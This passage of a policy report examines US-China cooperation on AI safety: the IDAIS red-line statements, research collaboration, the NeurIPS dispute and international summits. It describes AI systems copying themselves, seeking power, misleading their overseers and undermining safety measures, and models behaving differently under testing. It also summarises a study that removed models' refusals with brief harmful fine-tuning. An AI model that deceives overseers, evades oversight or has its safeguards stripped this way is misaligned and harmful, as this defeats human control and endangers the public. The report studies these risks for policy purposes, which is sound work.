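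The Oxford statement also proposed "red lines" but did not specify them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. Nobody could do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The scientists filled in the list at the second meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, shortened in the table. The last column lists some questions a regulator would have to settle.

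| Red line | No AI system should ... | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | be able to copy or improve itself, or create an equally able system, without explicit human approval and assistance | How much a person has to do to count as assisting |
| Power-seeking | act to unduly increase its power and influence | Whether an agent that opens extra cloud accounts to finish a task does so "unduly" |
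| Weapons | substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Whether to compare the system with a search engine, a textbook or an expert |
| Cyberattack | be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How to treat tools that defenders use to test their own networks |
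| Deception | be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

Three of the five lines forbid a system from having a particular ability, even if it never uses it. This strict standard may be unworkable for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at finding flaws for defenders to fix is usually good at exploiting them too.

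The scientists wanted governments to enforce the lines by registering large training runs and denying market access to countries whose rules failed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, for example through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

### Venice: three proposals for enforcement

In September 2024 the group met in Venice to work out how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals.

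The first is for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a response).

The second is a safety assurance framework, which puts an early-warning threshold below each red line. A model under the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model was above it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The scientists wanted more than test results because tests give only a rough picture of what a model can do.

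The third is a set of global funds for research on safety and verification. Many governments and philanthropists would contribute, so that no single country controlled the research. Some of the money would pay for developing ways to check the claims of developers or other states without exposing secrets.

Futurism complained that the Venice statement was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might come about. The criticism is fair if you read only that statement, but it refers readers to the Beijing list for the dangers.

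### Shanghai and London: dangers already present

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive people. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future problem, but the 32 signatories now said that some existing systems had shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety measures, according to IDAIS.

The scientists asked developers to test models thoroughly, attack their own safeguards and monitor models before and after release. They asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. They also wanted research on building systems that are safe from the start.

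The Shanghai red lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines cover abilities. Actions are easier to define, but regulators who rely on rules against actions may detect a problem only once the system has acted, so they would probably need both kinds of rule.

The London meeting, at the Royal Society on 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to people who misuse AI. Its statement predicts that non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It considers some damage already likely because preparation has been too slow. For cyberattacks, the signatories recommended that:

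- governments strengthen hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and the leading AI countries each learn to test models for hacking ability
- governments and developers agree on levels of ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, through a "legal compact" as well as voluntary promises
- developers give trusted defenders early access and check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models
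- countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another, and invest in replacing old software

In the statement, the scientists described delays as particularly important for open-weight models. Later that year, Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, a small example of what the scientists wanted.

To reduce biological risks, the scientists recommended that developers of closed models strengthen refusals, identity checks and monitoring. For open models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, one of the few precautions that could work after release. They expected this only to slow the spread of such knowledge until better safeguards exist. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, which could stop someone from turning a dangerous design into a real pathogen.

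In London, the scientists in effect gave up on part of the Beijing list of red lines. In 2024 they had said that no AI should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. By 2026 they assumed that frontier models had advanced hacking skills and discussed who should be allowed to use them. This was a sensible response to what had happened, but it shows how quickly a red line can lose its force if nobody enforces it.

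The demand for a third of research budgets also disappeared. The Venice statement replaced it with a "significant fraction" of global AI research spending, and the London statement gives no share. Concordia AI reports that a speaker at one of its World AI Conference forums suggested 10%.

The London statement's focus on non-state actors probably makes it easier for both governments to accept, because both have an interest in stopping criminals and terrorists. But it leaves out what the governments accuse each other of. For example, the statement would not cover the espionage that Anthropic alleges a Chinese state group carried out using Claude, or a similar operation by an American agency.

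### Other unofficial channels

Some unofficial talks began earlier and deal with military AI. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms to help the two sides understand each other.

A glossary would be useful because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety (preventing accidents) or security (stopping attackers). The Chinese title of the 2025 company commitments uses the word once, and the English title translates it as "Security and Safety" (Secrss, 2025). Officials discussing AI *anquan* could easily think they agree when one side means runaway systems and the other means foreign hackers. The phrase "major military operation" from the Shenzhen summit would also benefit from a shared definition.

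Other meetings in 2023 were closed and included American companies. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva the previous July and October. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. Such meetings can be franker than IDAIS because nobody has to sign anything afterwards, but they are much harder for outsiders to judge because they leave no text to compare with later policy.

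Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum do much of the work of keeping Chinese and Western scientists in touch between major meetings. Concordia AI brings Western researchers to forums at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference and explains Chinese policy to English readers. Its 2025 crisis workshop had participants from four continents. The Safe AI Forum sent a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026 to discuss safety research with Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). These contacts matter because scientists who have worked together for years can ask each other awkward questions by email instead of waiting for the next conference.

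Singapore's government runs a parallel channel with the narrower aim of agreeing on which safety research should come first. It gathered scientists for this in April 2025 and again in May 2026. Researchers can act on shared priorities without waiting for a treaty. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the 2025 priorities because AI agents had become more capable and more common, and misuse had grown.

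### What Pugwash achieved

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Venice meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned about nuclear war. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the meeting and so had some reason to choose a flattering comparison. The manifesto led to a 1957 conference of scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Soviet and Western scientists kept meeting under that name throughout the Cold War, and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

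Pugwash is a good comparison because historians can trace particular ideas from its meetings into government. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists there proposed using sealed, automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. The governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the test ban treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

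Even this success was partial, but the idea was specific, was unlikely to have come from a diplomat, and appeared in a leader's letter within months.

In one respect, the AI scientists are in a weaker position than the people at Pugwash, many of whom had built nuclear weapons or advised governments on them. States owned all of those weapons, whereas companies own the frontier AI models, and most IDAIS signatories are academics who don't work for those companies.

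### Did the red lines reach Chinese policy?

The Chinese government certainly knew about the red lines, because its officials attended the Beijing meeting. A press report relayed by Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* called their attendance a sign of tacit endorsement. IDAIS says the officials were enthusiastic, but as the organiser it was unlikely to report otherwise.

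TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* six months later. Its warning about a future AI that copies itself and acquires outside resources closely resembles the first two red lines.

There are other explanations for the match. Researchers writing in English had discussed self-copying and power-seeking AI well before the Beijing meeting, and the drafters could have read their work. Control had also been a theme of Chinese policy for years. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already called for AI to be safer, more reliable and more controllable. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, traces official Chinese interest in governing AI to a 2017 plan. IDAIS may have helped sharpen the wording, but the documents don't show that it did.

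A second possible link is between the Shanghai dialogue and the Chinese companies' safety commitments. The dialogue ended on 25 July 2025. The next day the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and its partners released the new version of the commitments. Two CAICT staff members, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, had just signed the Shanghai statement.

The timing is weak evidence that one project directly influenced the other, because rewriting a text for more than 20 companies takes time and the companies' first version dates from December 2024. More likely, the same people were working on both projects and took ideas from one to the other. CAICT also left "frontier risks" undefined, although the scientists had been defining them for more than a year.

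The best match is the voluntary risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published that July. Its red lines cover every Beijing topic except power-seeking, under nearly the same names. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue. The dialogues seem very likely to have had some influence on the framework, but influence may have run in both directions. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed warning lines below red lines at a conference in July 2024, two months before the Venice statement proposed early-warning thresholds.

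There is less evidence that warnings from IDAIS have reached China's top leaders. Before the 2025 World AI Conference, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and IDAIS signatory, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summary does not specify which dangers they discussed. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned publicly in July that self-improving AI could escape human control. He did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements, so China's leaders could have heard the same warning without IDAIS.

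As far as anyone knows, Xi himself first mentioned loss of control over AI in a public speech in July 2026. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant what safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, had suggested a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. The same phrase can therefore refer to different worries in different documents.

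Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a more convincing account of how unofficial contacts matter. It traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts then took part in international forums and statements, including the 2023 British summit, while they built support at home. On this account, foreign contact had a real effect even if no wording from the statements ends up in law, because it helped Chinese scientists who were already worried win an argument inside China.

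The 2024 nuclear statement is weak evidence that unofficial talks influenced governments. Human control over nuclear weapons was already American policy, although unofficial talks on military AI had been going on for five years by then. The incident channel of September 2026 is slightly stronger evidence, since scientists meeting in Venice had called for incident reporting and contingency plans two years earlier. However, think tanks had also proposed an AI hotline, and officials had an obvious model in nuclear hotlines.

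*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, says the Oxford and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations. That may be true, at least in the sense that negotiators had read them. In March 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement when it proposed its own red lines. The idea of red lines has therefore spread among organisations that advise governments, but the Pugwash scientists achieved more with their seismic stations.

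Contact with the two governments has also been uneven. The scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but accounts of the Venice and London meetings mention no serving American official. If the aim is a deal between the two governments, someone also has to persuade the American government.

### What critics say

IDAIS has a small permanent core of signatories and a fair amount of turnover around it, although a common complaint is that the same few senior scientists attend every time. According to IDAIS's published lists and FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, 58 people signed at least one of the first four statements, and 30 of them signed only one. Seven signed all four: the four founders, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two of the organisers. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories had signed before.

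Members of the core also write together elsewhere. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case in *Science*, with Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua among the co-authors. Because the same people sign repeatedly, a reader who counts statements could overestimate how many scientists agree. The overlap also helps, since people who know each other can resume where they left off. A more serious problem is that none of the four lists shows anyone as an employee of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

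Critics also doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely, and they are certainly less free to do so than a professor in Berkeley. Some are close to the state, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed three of the first four statements. After the Beijing meeting, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described "remarkable agreement", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). That agreement could reflect shared beliefs, careful selection of guests, or limits on what the Chinese side could dispute.

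Scientists constrained by their government can still be informative participants. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash, and Western governments paid attention partly for that reason. If prominent Chinese experts can publicly endorse model registration and independent audits, Beijing probably doesn't consider those ideas unacceptable. Their endorsement is weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign.

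The statements are also not binding. More than three years after the Oxford statement, no leading developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety. Zhang Peng signed a red line against AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and two years later his company released GLM-5.3, whose hacking capabilities worried even its makers. Defenders of the dialogues can reply that unofficial talks are meant to prepare ideas for governments to adopt later, not to bind anyone, but this defense would be stronger if governments had adopted more of those ideas.

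Some fear that the meetings leak useful knowledge. A detailed discussion of how to test a model for hacking skills can teach people something about hacking, and the London signatories warned that research on biological defences could accidentally advance weapons. The risk from IDAIS looks small because its published recommendations concern institutions, thresholds and broad precautions, none of which would help anyone train a better model. Closed meetings between company researchers deserve more caution. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua's security centre, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can work out what evidence of safety to require without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Keeping weights and trade secrets out of the discussion would be a sensible limit for such meetings.

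The hardest objection to answer is that the dialogues lend respectability to a state that uses "safety" to justify censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's 2025 standards carry out the party's information control in the name of AI safety. A famous Western scientist photographed with Chinese officials at a safety event may help them blur the difference between AI safety and censorship. Pugwash faced a similar charge in the early 1960s, when staff of a US Senate subcommittee accused it of serving Soviet propaganda.

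The more precisely the scientists describe the behaviour they want to prevent, the harder it is for either government to use their names for something else. The Beijing statement gives some protection against this because it defines the danger narrowly, and none of its five red lines concerns political speech. The Oxford statement is less precise. It lists "compelling misinformation" among the near-term risks without specifying who would decide what counts, so a censor could quote it in support of censorship.

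## Joint research and the movement of researchers

Only a few dozen people attend the scientists' dialogues. Many more Chinese and American AI researchers know each other through writing papers together, or because one moved to the other's country to study or work. Those who move often keep working with the colleagues they left behind. Both governments have made such contact harder since 2018, for safety research as well as for work that makes models more capable.

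### How much the two countries publish together

Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes the annual AI Index, counted 9,660 AI papers in 2021 with authors in both the United States and China, five times as many as in 2010. Researchers in the United States and Britain, the next most prolific pair of countries, wrote 3,560 together.

The databases differ on whether growth had already stopped by then. The AI Index had counted more than 10,000 joint papers in 2020, as Feng noted in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. But Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found a rise of about 3% between the same two years.

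Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2025. They place the peak of international collaboration between 2017 and 2021 and call the years since a "strategic bifurcation".

Raw counts of joint papers and citations between two countries can rise even as the countries drift apart, because both now publish far more than they used to. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) allows for this by comparing the actual number of links between countries with the number expected at random. If two countries would write 1,000 papers together if their researchers chose partners at random, but they write only 500, they collaborate less than their size would predict, even if 500 is a record. On this kind of measure, the United States and China have long been diverging, both in co-authorship and in citations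 of each other's work.

The latest count of joint papers covers a single conference, NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious in AI. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, which Knight wrote for WIRED, found that 141 of the papers in 2025 involved both American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, which is too small a change to show a trend. Knight used an AI coding tool to sort the papers, so the counts may contain some errors.

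The decline is clearer in technology research as a whole. Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that an Australian think tank analysed more than 7 million papers in 74 fields and found that Americans took part in only a quarter of China's collaborations. A decade earlier, they took part in more than half.

The best figures on international co-authorship in AI safety run to 2022 and come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and kept that position for the rest of the period. However, most American safety papers had no foreign author.

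### What researchers gain by working together

*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 5 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. It assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the head of the laboratory, and measured the paper's impact by its citations in the first two years.

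Researchers with foreign partners may be more successful to begin with, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The team therefore matched joint papers with otherwise similar papers that one country produced without the other. The joint papers had more impact throughout the period.

Matching can only remove differences that are recorded in the data. Two laboratories may work across a dozen time zones only when an idea looks unusually promising, and no database records how promising an idea looked at the start. Joint papers do better, but it is less certain that collaboration is the reason. Citations also measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it makes AI safer.

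The same study has stronger evidence on how joint work comes about. AlShebli and colleagues compared scientists who had moved between the two countries with scientists who had not, matching them by career length, publications and citations.

| Scientists | Collaboration rate with the other country |
|---|---|
| In China, moved from the United States | 54% |
| In China, did not move from the United States | 3% |
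| In the United States, moved from China | 42% |
| In the United States, did not move from China | 1.5% |

Scientists who moved to the United States kept up ties with former colleagues longer than those who moved to China. Among those who moved to China, the collaboration rate fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% ten years later. Among those who moved to the United States, it rose from 45% to 51%.

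Judging by their names, at least 96% of the researchers who moved in each direction had Asian ancestry. Measures that make Chinese-born scientists feel unwelcome in America therefore affect the people who do the most to connect the two countries.

### Where the researchers train and work

The best data on AI talent come from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank that works on relations with China. It sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and 2022, and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The table combines figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) with one from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

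| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Researchers at American institutions who had studied in China | 27% | 38% |

American institutions employed a smaller share of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 than in 2019, and relied more on people who had studied in China.

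Most of those people have stayed. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 with a first degree from China who were working or studying at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. If the 100 were a random sample of a larger group, the true share who stayed would probably lie between 79% and 92%. The share who stayed is close to the older pattern, in which about nine in ten Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years.

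This is good evidence that the United States keeps established researchers, but it can't show how many younger ones never came. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share of China's best AI researchers now spend their whole careers in China. The 2022 survey also suggested this, but did not publish an exact figure.

The few who return can also matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to found Moonshot. Five of the others became professors at leading Chinese universities. An American official could see Yang as a competitor whom the United States trained, while a safety researcher might see someone who has old colleagues in America and can read their work without a translator.

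### How the barriers work

Visa restrictions affect students first. From 2018, the US government restricted student visas and considered banning Chinese students altogether. Applicants waited a long time for renewals, and some didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. Border officers questioned some Chinese graduate students and turned others away, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). Students with visas may still skip a foreign conference or a visit home for fear of not getting back in.

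Investigations affect researchers who are already settled in the United States. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese espionage and technology theft, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, investigated hundreds of scientists. Many of the most prominent prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt racially profiled by the US government. AlShebli and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a marked fall in joint life-science papers after the investigations. Scientists in that study said they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with China, including projects that no rule forbade.

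Funding rules have a similar effect. American agencies require grant applicants to disclose foreign posts and money, and universities may tell researchers to check a partner against sanctions and export-control lists. None of this prohibits an ordinary paper with a colleague in Shanghai, but it makes that paper more trouble than one with a colleague in London.

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years in a narrower form that covers basic research and excludes critical technologies such as AI. University researchers can write papers together without the agreement, but it gives government laboratories no framework for joint work on AI, including AI safety.

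China also has barriers to joint research. Its data laws require a security review before anyone sends "important data" abroad, so a Chinese team may be unable to share the records behind a result. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In 2020 the science ministry encouraged scholars to publish in Chinese journals and gave less weight to international ones, so a young academic seeking promotion has less reason to look for a foreign co-author.

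### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

The organisers of NeurIPS said in a handbook published on 23 March 2026 that American law required them to reject papers from sanctioned institutions (*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, 2026). The rule appeared to exclude Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*).

The China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away from NeurIPS unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology went further, saying it would stop paying for scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers when it assessed their work. The association said the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*).

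The organisers backed down within days. NeurIPS (2026) explained that its handbook had linked to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) had described the rule as applying only to the Treasury's main list of sanctioned parties. The organisers' account is first-hand and would explain why so many Chinese companies seemed to be affected. The corrected policy matches that of other large computing societies and still excludes institutions that the law requires the conference to refuse.

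China had unusual leverage in this dispute. In 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). A full boycott would have deprived the conference of its largest national group.

The episode shows how a clerical mistake can nearly close one of the main places where Chinese and Western safety researchers read each other's work. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so some researchers who cannot get an American visa will be able to present in Sydney or Paris.

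### Which safety research rivals can share

Some of the caution behind these barriers is reasonable, because safety research can also help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could reveal unrelated secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

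They then judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research: verification (ways to check claims about an AI system or a data centre), protocols (agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
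|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that countries can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on the other two areas, though they don't advise governments to avoid those. The United States set a precedent for this kind of sharing in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

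The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might rate some areas differently. Verification may seem riskier to the Chinese government, whose internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in its chips. The paper also does not assess the benefits of working on each area. Protocols are rated as safe partly because they record what both sides already know, so the safest area to work on may not be the most useful.

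### Two examples

American and Chinese scientists might want to develop a procedure for checking that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Counting operations does not improve a model, so the first two risks are small. The third is more serious, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips might also learn how its owner protects it. The scientists could avoid most of this risk during development by testing the procedure on a small cluster built for the purpose. The remaining danger is that one side slips in a flaw that would let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

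Suppose the same scientists now want to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Textbook questions would reveal little, because anyone can find the answers with a search engine. A good test needs questions about the steps where real attempts fail, along with correct answers. A weapons maker who obtained the test could learn from the questions which steps matter most and use the answers to help with them.

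The scores are sensitive too, because a team that wanted to build a dangerous model could use the test to measure its progress. Testers also need ways to draw out everything a model can do, and some of these methods improve models in general. For example, telling a model to think step by step raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers later put that instruction into their products.

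The two countries could still usefully agree on what a test for biological risk should measure and what score should delay a release, while each keeps its own questions secret. A shared standard could also require testers to check whether a model's answers are correct, which CAISI did not do for GLM-5.2. Early experiments suggest that a secure computer could run one party's test on another party's model without exposing the questions.

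Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, in which each side works separately towards a common goal, as opposed to collaboration, in which they do the work together. The biological test suits coordination, but the training check suits collaboration because neither country would trust a method that the other had designed alone.

### What the scientists agreed on in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus is the broadest agreement so far between Chinese and Western scientists on which safety research should come first. Its first edition drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The 2026 edition involved a similar number from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese organisations, and one of the three lead writers works for Concordia AI in Beijing.

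Company researchers also took part, whereas the IDAIS lists include few of them. Contributors to the 2026 edition came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list names nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which are among the most important developers, or from CAISI, the main American testing body. If NeurIPS had kept its original rule, Huawei's contributor could not have presented a paper there on the global research priorities they had helped to set.

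The 2026 Singapore Consensus sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. The last is new in 2026, because the scientists think that recent accidents and misuse have shown the limits of prevention. Several of their priorities concern problems that affect both countries:

- removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models, and making models forget dangerous knowledge in a way that later training can't easily reverse
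- testing models that can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result
- checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems
- building hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing secrets

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Scientists from Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to a document that describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

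The document borrows from Bucknall and colleagues the idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. But it includes risk evaluations among these areas, whereas Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation. Both can be right if the scientists in Singapore meant sharing methods for running reliable tests rather than the contents of a test on pathogens.

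Agreeing on a long list of priorities is easier than giving any of them up. The document also leaves out policy, which probably made agreement easier. The organisers circulated drafts and revised them after comments, so the named contributors do not necessarily support every line.

A companion report on AI agents comes closer to a shared protocol. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each one. Engineers in China and the United States could both apply these principles without exchanging data.

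Chinese and Western scientists also run experiments together. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), researchers in Santa Barbara and Shanghai trained eight open models from American, Chinese and other developers on about 100 harmful examples. About an hour of training on a single chip made the models comply with dangerous requests, and they remained as useful as before for ordinary ones. Publishing the method helped attackers a little, but the paper also gave both countries early evidence that refusal training would not protect an open model.

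Three years later, evaluators still find models whose safeguards fail against simple techniques. The Singapore document says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More joint research would not by itself get these methods used, because that depends on what governments require and what companies choose to do.

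## International forums where China and the West both sit

Only governments can require AI safeguards, and most governments are not part of the talks between the United States and China. They instead discuss AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations, at conferences on military AI and, since July 2026, in an organisation that China created. None of these forums can order a company to test a model or delay its release. They mostly produce agreed wording, along with some shared research.

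### Four AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Inviting China was controversial, but the British government considered China's participation critical, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed, acknowledges that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but doesn't commit the signatories to any particular safeguard.

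At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds above which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added protections. A model might cross such a threshold if it could help someone build a biological weapon or evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. Separately, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds for their own models. Z.ai was the only mainland Chinese company among them, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed the same pledge in Paris the next year.

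By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved from danger to investment and access. US Vice President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China and about 60 others signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance objected to regulation that might hold back the industry, while the British government said the text was vague on global governance and did too little on national security.

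A year later in New Delhi, all four main parties signed a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

| Summit | Text | China | United States | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
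| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The only texts that both China and the United States have signed require very little of them. China may still be open to risk thresholds, however. Nine months after Seoul, the Chinese experts who launched CnAISDA called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Their document does not bind the Chinese government, but they are unlikely to have presented it at an official side event of the Paris summit if Beijing considered the idea unacceptable.

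### A shared account of the evidence

The most useful result of the Bletchley summit may be the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The report does not recommend policies, so a government can support it without promising anything.

Chinese experts helped produce the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its international advisory panel, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. China also backed the second edition, published in February 2026. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

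A common reference like this saves some argument, because officials in Beijing and London can start from the same description of a risk. However, the report depends on what others publish. Western companies have published more than Chinese ones about their models' dangerous capabilities, so it probably covers American models more fully than Chinese ones.

### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China worked together at the UN more easily than they do now. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. The Chinese one also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing can cite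 in arguing against export controls.

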